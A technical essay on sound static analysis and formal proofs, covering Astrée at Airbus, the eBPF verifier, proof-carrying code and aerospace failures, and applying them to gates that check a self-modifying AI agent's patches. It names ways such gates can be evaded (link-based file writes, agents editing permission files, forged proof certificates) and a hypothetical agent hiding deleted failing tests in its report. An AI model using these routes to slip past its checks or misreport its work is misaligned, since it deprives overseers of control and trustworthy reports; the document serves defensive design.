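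By 2005, Cousot and colleagues could report no false alarms on three programs:

| Lines of C | Analysis time | Memory | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 46 minutes | 599 MB | 0 |
| 226,000 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 1.3 GB | 0 |
| 400,000 | 11 hours 48 minutes | 2.2 GB | 0 |

The largest program is nearly six times as long as the smallest and took about fifteen times as long to analyse. This growth in analysis time is acceptable for software that changes a few times a year, but a gate that receives patches every hour would have to reuse earlier results.

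Airbus was using Astrée on the A380's flight control software by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. Cousot (2007) gives the program's length as a million lines.

### What the Airbus engineers found

These figures come from the people who built Astrée. An attempt by other people to get the same result is a better test of the method, and Delmas and Souyris describe one by Airbus engineers in *Astrée* (2007). The engineers analyzed a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms.

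Many of these came from a routine called SYNC. In one case its output range was 200 times as wide as its input range, and after a signal had passed through the routine twice, the analyser could no longer rule out an overflow. None of Astrée's settings helped. The engineers sent a short example to the developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often. The developers added an option to make it widen less, which left 327 alarms.

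The next group of alarms came from a routine that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table that the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor cannot be zero. But Astrée had merged all possible table positions into one range, which lost the information that the two entries were neighbours. After the engineers added a directive that made Astrée analyse each position separately before merging the results, 11 alarms remained.

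A partitioning directive affects only precision, so a mistake in it cannot hide an error. Astrée also has a directive that gives the analyser a fact to assume without proof. The engineers used it to state that a sine is between −1 and 1. A gate could safely let the proposer write partitioning directives, but it should not let the proposer supply facts that the checker assumes without proof.

The two Airbus papers describe two of the last 11 alarms in detail, and both were genuine. One was for a division by the sum of two hardware registers. The code checks that each register holds at least 25 but then reads them again for the division, and the hardware could change them in between. The other, which Souyris and Delmas describe, was for storing 3,090,427,953 in a signed 32-bit integer, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard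 does not specify the result.

Delmas and Souyris say the engineers reduced the number of alarms to zero, while the companion paper says they reduced the number of *false* alarms to zero. The companion paper's wording is safer because better analysis cannot remove a genuine alarm. To remove one, someone has to change the code or justify a new assumption about the environment it runs in.

The engineers were not experts in static analysis, so this is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory. But they still needed help from Astrée's developers. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise to be practical, in which case the supplier has to adapt the tool. They saw this with a second program, which formats messages and is on the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. It reads a starting position and a length from the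 same row of a table, and their sum is always small enough. Astrée combined the largest starting position with the largest length, although these are in different rows, and raised a false alarm. Removing the alarm took both a partitioning directive and a change to the analyser.

### Why every alarm matters

It may seem reasonable to accept a program with one or two alarms that look minor. The trouble is that an alarm can affect the analysis of everything after it. Suppose i is between 0 and 10, the array t has four elements, and x is 1:

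```
t[i] = 0;
y = 1 / x;
```

Astrée raises an alarm on the first line but not on the second. If i is greater than 3, the first line writes outside the array, possibly onto x, and the second line may then divide by zero. Since nobody can predict what a C program will do after such an error, Astrée assumes the program stops there. It then analyzes the rest of the program only for runs in which i is at most 3.

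If the alarm is false, dropping those runs loses nothing, because they can't happen. If it is genuine, the analysis no longer covers what the program may do after the error. A gate that waives an alarm without investigating it therefore risks letting through later errors as well as the one reported. Integer overflow is less serious, because Astrée continues with every result the overflow could produce.

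Blanchet and colleagues estimate that, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent on a program of a few hundred thousand lines, investigating the alarms by hand would take several person-years. Souyris and Delmas add that manual review is error-prone, so many false alarms also make the final verdict less reliable. When a gate receives frequent submissions, the only practical response to most alarms is to reject the submission automatically.

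### Loosening the restrictions

AstréeA extends Astrée to a less restrictive family of programs, those with several threads. Threads are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor and share memory. One thread can interrupt another at almost any point, so there are far too many possible orders to examine separately. As Miné explains in *AstréeA*, the analyser instead examines each thread by itself and records the values that thread may write to each shared variable. It then analyses the other threads on the assumption that those values could appear at any time.

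AstréeA's target was a group of Airbus programs, each with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines of C. Its first version finished in a few tens of hours but raised a few tens of thousands of alarms. The team then refined it as they had refined Astrée, by recording relations between shared variables and using the fact that the real scheduler runs on one processor core and follows strict priorities. By 2015, about a thousand alarms remained. The goal had been zero, according to *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a summary from ANR, the French agency that funded part of the project.

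Even these programs are quite restricted. They create all their threads at the start and use neither recursion nor dynamic memory allocation (Miné and Delmas, 2015, *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*). By 2015, Airbus was routinely using Astrée on simpler, single-threaded programs, with up to 650,000 lines of code at the highest safety level. It planned to count the results towards certification but had not yet done so.

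Astrée has been a commercial product since 2009 and now accepts many more programs than the original family. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 23.10* covers dynamically allocated memory, release 24.10 added reports of data races and deadlocks in C++, and release 25.04 added general support for C++23. But accepting a program is easier than analysing it precisely, and AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s more dynamic features can lead to unsatisfactory analysis times and results. Typical agent scaffolding, with its strings, dictionaries and concurrent requests, is further from the original family than the programs AstréeA analysed. A gate built on this approach would probably raise many false alarms unless its designers restricted the code.

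### Could a machine have found the ellipse?

People found the ellipsoid domain by reading code. Counterexample-guided refinement is the obvious way to automate this. When a checker raises an alarm, the procedure looks for a real run that causes the error. If there is none, it adds a fact that rules out the false run and tries again.

This kind of refinement can go on forever. *Varieties of Static Analyzers* describes a loop that increases x and y together from 0, after which they should be equal. The checker SLAM, which uses such refinement, rules out the false case x = 1 and y = 0, then x = 2 and y = 1, and so on, without ever finding the general relation between them. Astrée proves the equality without a false alarm.

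The filter is much harder. Cousot and colleagues argue that a refinement procedure would have only a finite list of cases in which an interval or octagon fails to be stable. It would have to derive the ellipse from these cases, along with a way to store it and algorithms to compute with it. Blanchet and colleagues likewise call designing domains a "purely intellectual process" that nobody had yet automated.

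That argument is convincing against procedures that rule out one false run at a time, but it doesn't show that the work needs a human. Control engineers have long proved systems stable by finding a quadratic quantity that shrinks at every step, and a current language model could plausibly recognise the filter and suggest the right quantity. The new domain would still need a proof that its transfer functions are sound, including their treatment of rounding.

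## Choosing the property and stating the assumptions

Astrée's proofs show that Airbus's control programs have no run-time errors, provided that the inputs stay within their declared ranges and the run doesn't outlast the cap on clock ticks. Any proof about a program shows that every run has some property if the assumptions hold. A correct proof can still mislead if an assumption is false or the property leaves out something important, and both have happened in aircraft and rockets.

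### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began with a number too large for the format that had to hold it.

The rocket had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Part of it converted a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. When the value exceeded 32,767, the largest such integer, the conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The standby unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer,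 which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, and nobody tested the units against it. The conversion served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running because Ariane 4 had once needed it to.

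A failed conversion is a run-time error, so a sound analyser would check for it. The analyser could have proved the conversion safe using a velocity bound from Ariane 4, and that proof would have been correct for Ariane 4. It would have had to raise an alarm if given Ariane 5's bound, so the analysis would have helped only if someone had updated the bound for the new rocket.

A gate can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent's tool-calling code stores the length of each argument in a 16-bit signed integer, and the proof that this is safe assumes that the model never writes more than 30,000 characters. A later modification raises the limit to 100,000. The tool-calling code has not changed, so a gate that analyses only the changed files will still accept the old proof.

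The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives, and giving the documents that justify those assumptions as much attention as the code. A gate can do part of this automatically if each proof lists, in machine-readable form, its assumptions and the settings they depend on. A change to one of those settings can then trigger a new check of every proof that relies on it.

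### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

The aircraft had three units that supplied its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the other values, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then took a current one. On this flight, one unit sent brief false values, or spikes. When a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers used it as the current value and pushed the nose down.

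The 1.2-second rule was a fix for an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, two units were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the one that was right. Airbus redesigned the method and put the new version through safety assessment, simulation and testing. The company considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the design could cope with them. The European regulator told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at this kind of change.

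Proving that the software had no run-time errors, or that the code matched its requirements, would not have revealed the problem, because the flaw was in the requirements. Airbus generated much of the code from them automatically, which prevents translation mistakes but reproduces any mistakes in the requirements themselves. The ATSB distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete. A checker does only verification. The ATSB also reports widespread agreement that when software contributes to an accident, the fault is usually in the requirements.

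The flaw might have come to light if engineers had checked that the computers never command a steep pitch-down while two units agree on a normal angle, whatever values the third unit sends. Allowing any values covers faults that nobody has thought of, just as an analysis of the tool-calling code can treat the model's output as any string. No sound checker could have accepted the 1.2-second rule as satisfying that property. But somebody would have had to write the property down, and Airbus's engineers worked from the faults they knew about. In their experience, a flight produced very few spikes, if any.

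### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down and lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists the software design of the elevator and aileron computers as a possible contributing factor. These computers move control surfaces on the tail and wings.

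Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the vulnerability to one type of computer running software version L104. Airbus had listed the installation of this version under the heading "Supporting Safety Beyond Standard". Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected, so airlines had to go back to one of them before the next flight. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC.

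Airbus gave radiation as the explanation, but investigators had not confirmed it by May 2026. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, mentions only a computer malfunction, but a separate EASA notice confirms that a software update introduced the susceptibility.

If Airbus is right, a particle probably flipped a bit in the computer's memory or processor. An ordinary proof about source code assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. Suppose an analyser has proved that a variable never exceeds 200. If the variable holds 100, one flipped bit can change it to 16,484.

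Software can protect against this to some extent. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes landing gear software for the A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, but says anyone outside the investigation can only guess.

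To prove that such a defence works, the checker needs a model of the machine in which a stored bit may flip at any moment. It can then prove that a majority vote among three copies returns the right value as long as at most one copy is wrong. The proof is easy, but it assumes that no second flip occurs before the program repairs the first and that no flip hits the processor during the vote.

Other programs are more likely than solar radiation to cause unexpected changes to an agent's data. Suppose the checker proves that the tool-calling code never alters its list of permitted tools, and the code reads that list from a file. An agent with shell access may still be able to edit the file, and nothing in the tool-calling code would show this.

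### Safety, liveness and pairs of runs

A run is the sequence of states a program passes through, and the simplest properties can be judged one run at a time. Every violation of a safety property happens within finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. "Never runs an unlisted tool" and the absence of run-time errors are both safety properties. Such properties are usually proved with an invariant that excludes the bad states.

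A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, as in "every request eventually gets a reply". No test, however long, can reveal a violation, because any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. The standard way to prove such a property is to find a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. For example, if a loop adds 2 to x while x is below 100, then 100 − x is a positive whole number whenever the loop body runs, and each pass lowers it by 2, so the loop must end.

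A gate that checks only for forbidden actions will pass a program that does nothing, and doing nothing can cause harm. Ariane's measuring units shut down on an error, as specified, and left the rocket without guidance. So the designer also needs to state what the program must do, preferably with a deadline. "Replies within five seconds" is a safety property if the clock is part of the state, and it is more useful than "replies eventually", which allows any delay.

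Other properties compare two runs. Take "no secret affects this output", and write out(p, s) for the output when the public input is p and the secret is s. The property is

out(p, s) = out(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

Noninterference requires that secrets not affect what an outside observer sees, and no single run can violate it. Suppose a patched agent sends "ready" to an outside server when the first bit of a password is 0 and "Ready" when it is 1. Either message looks harmless on its own, but the capitalization leaks the bit, and only a comparison of two runs with different first bits will show it.

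A similar formula covers "the new version agrees with the old one here":

new(x) = old(x) for all x in R,

where R contains the inputs that the patch should not affect. For the agent's forty-line fix, R could be all the arguments that the old code handled without crashing. This is probably the most useful property for routine bug fixes, because the old version serves as the specification and nobody has to write a new one. It also preserves any faults the old version had on R.

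One way to check such a property is to combine two copies of the program (or one copy of each version) into one program and prove that their outputs match at the end. That turns a question about pairs of runs into a safety property, but the analyser still needs a domain that relates the two copies. Octagons, for example, can express that the difference between two numerical outputs is always 0.

### Candidate properties for a self-modification

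The table takes some properties that the designer of a gate might want, roughly from the easiest to state to the hardest.

| Property | Can it be a formula over the code or weights? | Model of the world it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | Yes, over the code | The rules of the programming language, the processor and the input ranges |
| Bounded memory and time | Yes, over the compiled code | How long each instruction takes, and how slowly outside services may respond |
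| No writes to the gate or its logs | Yes, if all writes pass through code that the checker can see | The file system, its permissions and every other program with access |
| No information flow between named parts | Yes, over pairs of runs | Every channel that could carry information, possibly including timing |
| Outputs within bounds on a defined input region | Yes, over the weights and any surrounding code | The machine's arithmetic, plus evidence that the region covers the inputs that matter |
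| Honesty | Only for narrow substitutes | What the system believes, what its words mean and sometimes what is true |
| Being an improvement | Only relative to a chosen score | Future tasks, and what people will want from the system |

A check on file names can miss violations of "no writes to the gate or its logs." File systems allow links, so a file may have several names, and a patch that never mentions the log's path can still overwrite the log through a link. The patch could also start another program that does the writing. The property is much easier to prove if the operating system denies the agent's process all access to those files, because the proof then has to cover only a few permission settings instead of everything the agent might run.

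An information-flow proof covers only the channels included in its model. A program that compares a password with a guess one character at a time, and stops at the first mismatch, takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right. Even if the program prints only "wrong", an attacker can tell from its running time how many characters were correct. A proof about the printed output alone would be correct, but the attacker could still recover the password.

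The formula for a neural network's output bounds is short and requires the output f(x) to lie between two limits for every input x in a region R. For a network that steers a vehicle, R might be a range of speeds and distances. It is much harder to define a region of text that contains every way of asking for something dangerous, and a proof over a smaller region does not cover requests outside it.

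Honesty can sometimes be replaced by a narrower property that a checker can prove. Suppose an agent has to report how many tests its patch passed. The scaffold can copy the number from the test log into the report, and the checker can prove that the two numbers always match. But the agent can still mislead in the rest of the report, for example by omitting that it deleted the failing tests. A general formula for honesty would need an expression over the weights that is true exactly when the system believes a given statement, and no accepted definition of one exists.

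"Being an improvement" does look like a formula at first. Let D be the distribution of future tasks and U the usefulness of a result. Then the claim is

E[U(new(x))] ≥ E[U(old(x))], for x drawn from D.

The code and weights determine new and old, but not D or U. If the designer replaces D with a fixed list of benchmark questions and U with a score, the gate can run both versions and compare their scores. That leaves nothing to prove, although the designer still has to argue that the benchmark represents the real work.

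For any property, the gate should also check that the assumptions can all be true together. If one file limits an argument to at most 1,000 characters and another assumes at least 2,000, no run satisfies both, and a checker can "prove" any property. Replaying a few recorded runs and confirming that they meet every assumption is an easy way to catch this.

### Proofs about the world

The harder rows of the table require a description of the world as well as the program. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs covering both are the only path to controlling AI systems more capable than people. Much of their case rests on proofs being far easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI can search for a proof while a small, simple program checks it, and the AI cannot prove something false, however intelligent it is.

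*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three components that a guaranteed safe AI system would need: a world model that describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification and over-approximate those effects where feasible.

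Suppose an AI proposes a change to the program that controls a robot arm in a factory. The specification could be that the moving arm never touches a person, and the world model could include a maximum speed at which people move. The verifier would try to prove that the arm always stops before anyone could reach it. The proof would not depend on what people intend, because the model covers every movement up to that speed.

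Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this won't work for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so its guarantees apply to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Bodies and societies are too complex to model in the necessary detail, and nobody can measure their current state precisely enough. A proof about a physical machine can't be trusted from a distance either, because someone has to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the description. Dickson also doubts that AI will help enough before it becomes dangerous.

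That last doubt is less justified for finding proofs now that AI systems write long machine-checked proofs. But learning how a new molecule behaves in the human body takes experiments, however good those systems become at finding proofs.

Engineers have always relied on incomplete models, which is a natural reply to Dickson's other points. The model for the robot arm needs a limit on how fast a person walks, not a simulation of the person. This reply is good when the property holds in the worst case the model allows. It is much weaker for a system that gives people advice, under a specification that no answer may lead to serious harm. If the world model allows people to react to an answer in any way, every answer might lead to harm, and the verifier has to reject them all. For the verifier to accept any answer, the model must rule out some reactions, and only observation can justify that.

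Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. The overall bound is then

0.000001 + 0.01,

or just over 1 per cent, and a tighter proof would hardly change it. Something similar happened with the A330. Airbus's safety assessment had identified one scenario in which false angle-of-attack data could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The accident came from a different scenario, which the assessment had missed. It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB judged that this was within the certification limits. One event is weak evidence about a rate, but the assessment had presumably left out most of the risk.

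So Dickson seems right about honesty and improvement, at least for now, while world models look promising for machines whose surroundings can be described by a few measurable limits. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed for the British research funding agency ARIA, addresses this more tractable kind of problem. ARIA launched it in 2024 with £59 million to build a "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. The first grants were for mathematical theory, and the intended uses included energy and telecommunications networks, which engineers already model in detail. A gatekeeper that let useful plans through in one of those fields would be good evidence for the approach. It would be much weaker evidence that the approach works for an agent that rewrites its own prompts, because the effects of a prompt depend on how the model and its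 users respond to it.

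## Restricting changes to code and agent scaffolding

Airbus's control programs were already similar to one another before anyone built Astrée. Agent scaffolds vary much more, but the designer of a gate can make the proposed changes similar by limiting what the proposer may edit. The designer might allow edits only to a table of parameters, to a diagram that a fixed program turns into code, to code in a small language, or to any code that comes with a proof. Each option allows more useful changes than the one before it, but also gives the gate more to check.

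Coding agents already write parts of their own scaffolds, or harnesses, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes some self-improving systems that limit themselves to certain kinds of edit on a separate branch of the code.

### Parameter tables

Suppose the agent may edit only a table of settings, such as how many times its scaffold retries a failed tool call (0 to 5) and how long it waits for each reply (1 to 60 seconds). Because the code never changes, an analyser can analyse the program once, treating each setting as an unknown number within its range, as Astrée treats a sensor reading. Whatever it proves holds for every table whose values are within those ranges, so the gate only has to check that each setting is within its range.

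Separate limits on the number of retries and the wait may not be enough. If they allow five retries and a 60-second wait, a failing call can take six minutes. If the scaffold has to respond within two minutes, the analyser will raise an alarm, even though many of the permitted tables would meet that deadline. The designer could narrow both ranges, or add a rule that the number of attempts times the wait is at most 120 seconds. The gate can check this rule with one multiplication, but the analyser also needs an abstract domain that can use it, and neither intervals nor octagons can express a limit on a product.

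Every entry should be a number or a choice from a fixed list. If an entry can hold a shell command, the agent can write code by editing the table. The main drawback of this restriction is that the agent can tune its scaffold but can't repair it. For example, it could avoid the crash on very long arguments by lowering the length limit, but it couldn't fix the bug.

### Diagrams and a fixed generator

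A scaffold could also be specified with diagrams, as Airbus does for its control laws. The agent would arrange blocks such as "search", "run tests" and "summarise", and a generator that it can't edit would turn the diagram into code. If the generator puts a permission check before every tool call and never writes an unbounded loop, the code generated from any diagram has both properties.

Proving this requires showing that the generator translates each kind of block correctly and that connecting blocks preserves the properties. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof has this structure. They add that fixing a bug in a translation rule fixes it for every program at once, whereas a language model doing the translation offers no comparable guarantee. If proving the generator correct takes too much work, the gate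 can analyse the generated code each time, as Airbus did with Astrée.

L3M, an agent scaffold from Amazon, does something similar for Makefiles, which contain the commands for building a program (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). An agent may edit an ordinary Makefile, but L3M won't run the new version until a human has approved its exact text. For a restricted kind of Makefile, L3M generates every command itself and puts all the output in one directory, so it can run the build without approval.

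The agent can only combine blocks that already exist, and someone has to write and verify each new kind of block. A diagram can also connect safe blocks in a useless order.

### Patches in a small language

The agent's forty-line fix for long arguments needs real code. A designer can allow this but restrict the language in three ways:

- **Every loop has a fixed limit, and no function calls itself.** Every patch then terminates, as long as the functions it calls do.
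- **A patch may call only functions on a fixed list.** It can then affect the outside world only through functions whose behaviour the designer has already described to the checker.
- **A patch may not load code while it runs.** Otherwise it could download a script and execute it, and the checker would have to assume that the script might do anything.

These rules make an automatic proof of a patch's safety much more likely, but following them doesn't prove that the patch is safe. The proposer also can't use most ordinary libraries and has to find a limit for every loop, even one that would normally run until some condition holds.

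### The eBPF verifier

Linux already uses a gate of this kind. Its eBPF system lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Because the kernel has access to all of the machine's memory, a faulty program could crash the machine or expose its data. A static analyser, the eBPF verifier, therefore examines every program before it runs and accepts only those it can prove use memory safely and always terminate.

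The verifier is an abstract interpreter. It describes each 64-bit register in five abstract domains, as Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte explain in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026). Four are intervals, because the same bits can stand for different numbers depending on whether the program reads all 64 or only 32, and on whether it allows negative numbers. The fifth records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, 01x0 stands for 4 (0100) or 6 (0110), so the verifier can narrow the interval [2, 6] to [4, 6]. For a pointer, the verifier also tracks which block of memory it refers to and its offset within that block.

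Most analysers join the two sides of a branch, but the eBPF verifier follows each path separately. This is more precise, but the number of paths can double at every branch, so the verifier rejects a program if it has to examine too many instructions. Since 2019 the limit has been one million, counted across all paths. That year the verifier also began accepting loops that it can follow to the end within the limit. A loop that runs 20 instructions 10,000 times can use 200,000 of the million. For longer loops, a program can pass the loop's body to a kernel function that repeats it up to about 8 million times, without the verifier having to follow every pass.

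The verifier rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier stores the second piece's start and length as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. It adds them, gets [0, 1600], and rejects the program. The octagon domain could express that the start plus the length is at most 800, but Cai and colleagues consider such domains too slow and complex for the kernel.

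*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split a large program into smaller ones. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs in the kernel, had to split it into seven programs.

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. If a transfer function computes a range that is too narrow, the verifier may approve a memory access outside its buffer, and the program's author can then read or overwrite kernel memory. Researchers have found a number of bugs like this, many with fuzzers, which automatically generate large numbers of test cases.

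A tool called Agni now checks one part of the verifier, its arithmetic and jump operations. It translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to prove that these operations are sound. According to Cai and colleagues, Agni is part of the verifier's automated testing. It has proved the operations sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1.

Those proofs didn't prevent a different kind of failure. Suppose a register holds exactly 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The test can't succeed, but older versions of the verifier could miss this and analyse the path where it does. On that path, the interval was [0, 10] while the known bits gave 15, and combining the two produced the meaningless interval [15, 10]. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" and went on analysing code that no run could reach. Agni's soundness condition concerns only values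 that can occur, so it holds trivially on such a path.

These contradictions caused false alarms for years. In one incident, after a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs from the networking tool Cilium, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a fast check that finds the contradictions and skips the impossible paths, and its central operation is now part of Linux. The incident suggests that a gate should check a modification before the working version is replaced, so that a false alarm leaves the old version running.

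### Rewriting a patch until it passes

Unlike the team behind Astrée, a gate can reject code and have the proposer rewrite it. Suppose the rule is that patches may write files only under /work/. One patch picks a file name from a fixed list:

```
name = choose(["summary.txt", "errors.txt"])
write_file("/work/" + name, report)
```

The analyser can list both possible paths. Both are under /work/, so the patch passes. Another patch lets the user name the file:

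```
name = user_input
write_file("/work/" + name, report)
```

Every path still begins with "/work/", but ".." in a path means "the directory above". If the user types "../etc/passwd", the patch writes to /etc/passwd, which lists the machine's user accounts. The analyser must allow for any input, so it rejects the patch, and this alarm is genuine.

The proposer could add a test that the name doesn't contain "..". The patch would then be safe, but an analyser that records only how a string begins would still reject it. The designer could add a domain for strings that don't contain "..", but it is simpler to give the proposer a path function that the checker has already verified:

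```
def work_path(name):
    for part in name.split("/"):
        if part in ["", ".", ".."]:
            raise ValueError("invalid file name")
    return "/work/" + name
```

Only ".." leads from a directory to the one above it, and this function never returns a path with ".." as a component. Every path it returns is therefore under /work/, whatever the input. Once the checker has proved this, it can accept any patch that writes to `work_path(user_input)` without any information about the value of `user_input`.

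The argument covers only the text of the path, so a symbolic link at /work/data could still lead to another directory. In L3M, a machine-checked theorem shows that no path its file tools accept can, as written, lead outside the agent's directories, and the code that opens files refuses to follow symbolic links.

The designer can also remove `write_file` from the list of permitted functions, leaving only a function that always calls `work_path` first. Every patch in the language then satisfies the rule, and the gate only has to check which functions the patch calls.

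Human developers find this kind of rewriting tedious, but a language model can do it many times over. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs and their proofs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and revises both in response to the verifier's output until the verifier accepts them. The system succeeded on 725 of 782 problems in the DafnyBench benchmark.

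The proposer needs to know what to fix, and eBPF's error messages often don't make this clear. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the final message names the instruction where the verifier stopped, although the program lost the necessary fact earlier. It describes a correct program that the verifier rejects for an invalid memory access only because the compiler's optimisations were turned off. A more useful message for the second patch would be "name may contain '..'; use work_path". (Detailed messages would also help a proposer that was looking for gaps in the property.)

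Rewriting can change what a patch does. For example, `work_path` rejects the name "notes//today.txt", which Linux would accept. The gate should therefore run its tests on the final version, even if an earlier version passed them.

### Any code, with a certificate

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997. It lets someone run a program from an untrusted source without having to find a proof of its safety:

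1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that it satisfies the policy.
3. The consumer works out from the program a formula which, if true, guarantees that the program satisfies the policy.
4. The consumer checks every step of the proof and runs the program only if the proof establishes that formula.

The consumer only has to check the proof, which is easier than producing it, and doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone alters the program in transit, the consumer works out a new formula and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also satisfies the policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's actions, each of which would come with a certificate that it satisfies an agreed rule.

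Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, use certificates when the eBPF verifier can't prove an access safe. For the 800-byte buffer, the kernel writes a formula in which u is between 0 and 800 and the second piece of data ends after byte 800. A solver outside the kernel proves that this is impossible, because u + (800 − u) is always 800. The proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Cai and colleagues report that these projects let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

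But the kernel now depends on the program that checks the proofs. When Cai and colleagues tried to prove BCF's checker correct, they found 13 bugs in its roughly 5,000 lines of C. The checker did not check some proof steps. One of its rules was correct for ordinary integers but not for computer arithmetic, where a product can overflow. With signed 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 is −128, so the rule could derive a false statement. Since anything follows from a false statement, Cai and colleagues could write a 13-step certificate that "proved" every program safe. They confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker accepts forged certificates.

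They then built a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula cannot be satisfied. Keel also has proven limits on its time and memory, so nobody can stall the kernel with an enormous certificate. Overall, it was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula, and a few other components.

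A designer who wants certificates for arbitrary code also needs a precise mathematical description of the language the code is written in or the processor that runs it. Writing that description is a large task for a language like Python, whose libraries can do almost anything.

### What AI changes about the cost

For a long time, proofs took too much labor to be practical for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took about 20 person-years. AI systems now do much of this work. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs for Keel. The proof that connects Keel's C code to its specification is 52,398 lines long.

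The largest effort so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem that covers 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with the libraries' fuzz tests, which call a library with many generated inputs and look for crashes. They turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the compiled programs wouldn't crash on any permitted input.

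The proofs contain about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The report adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

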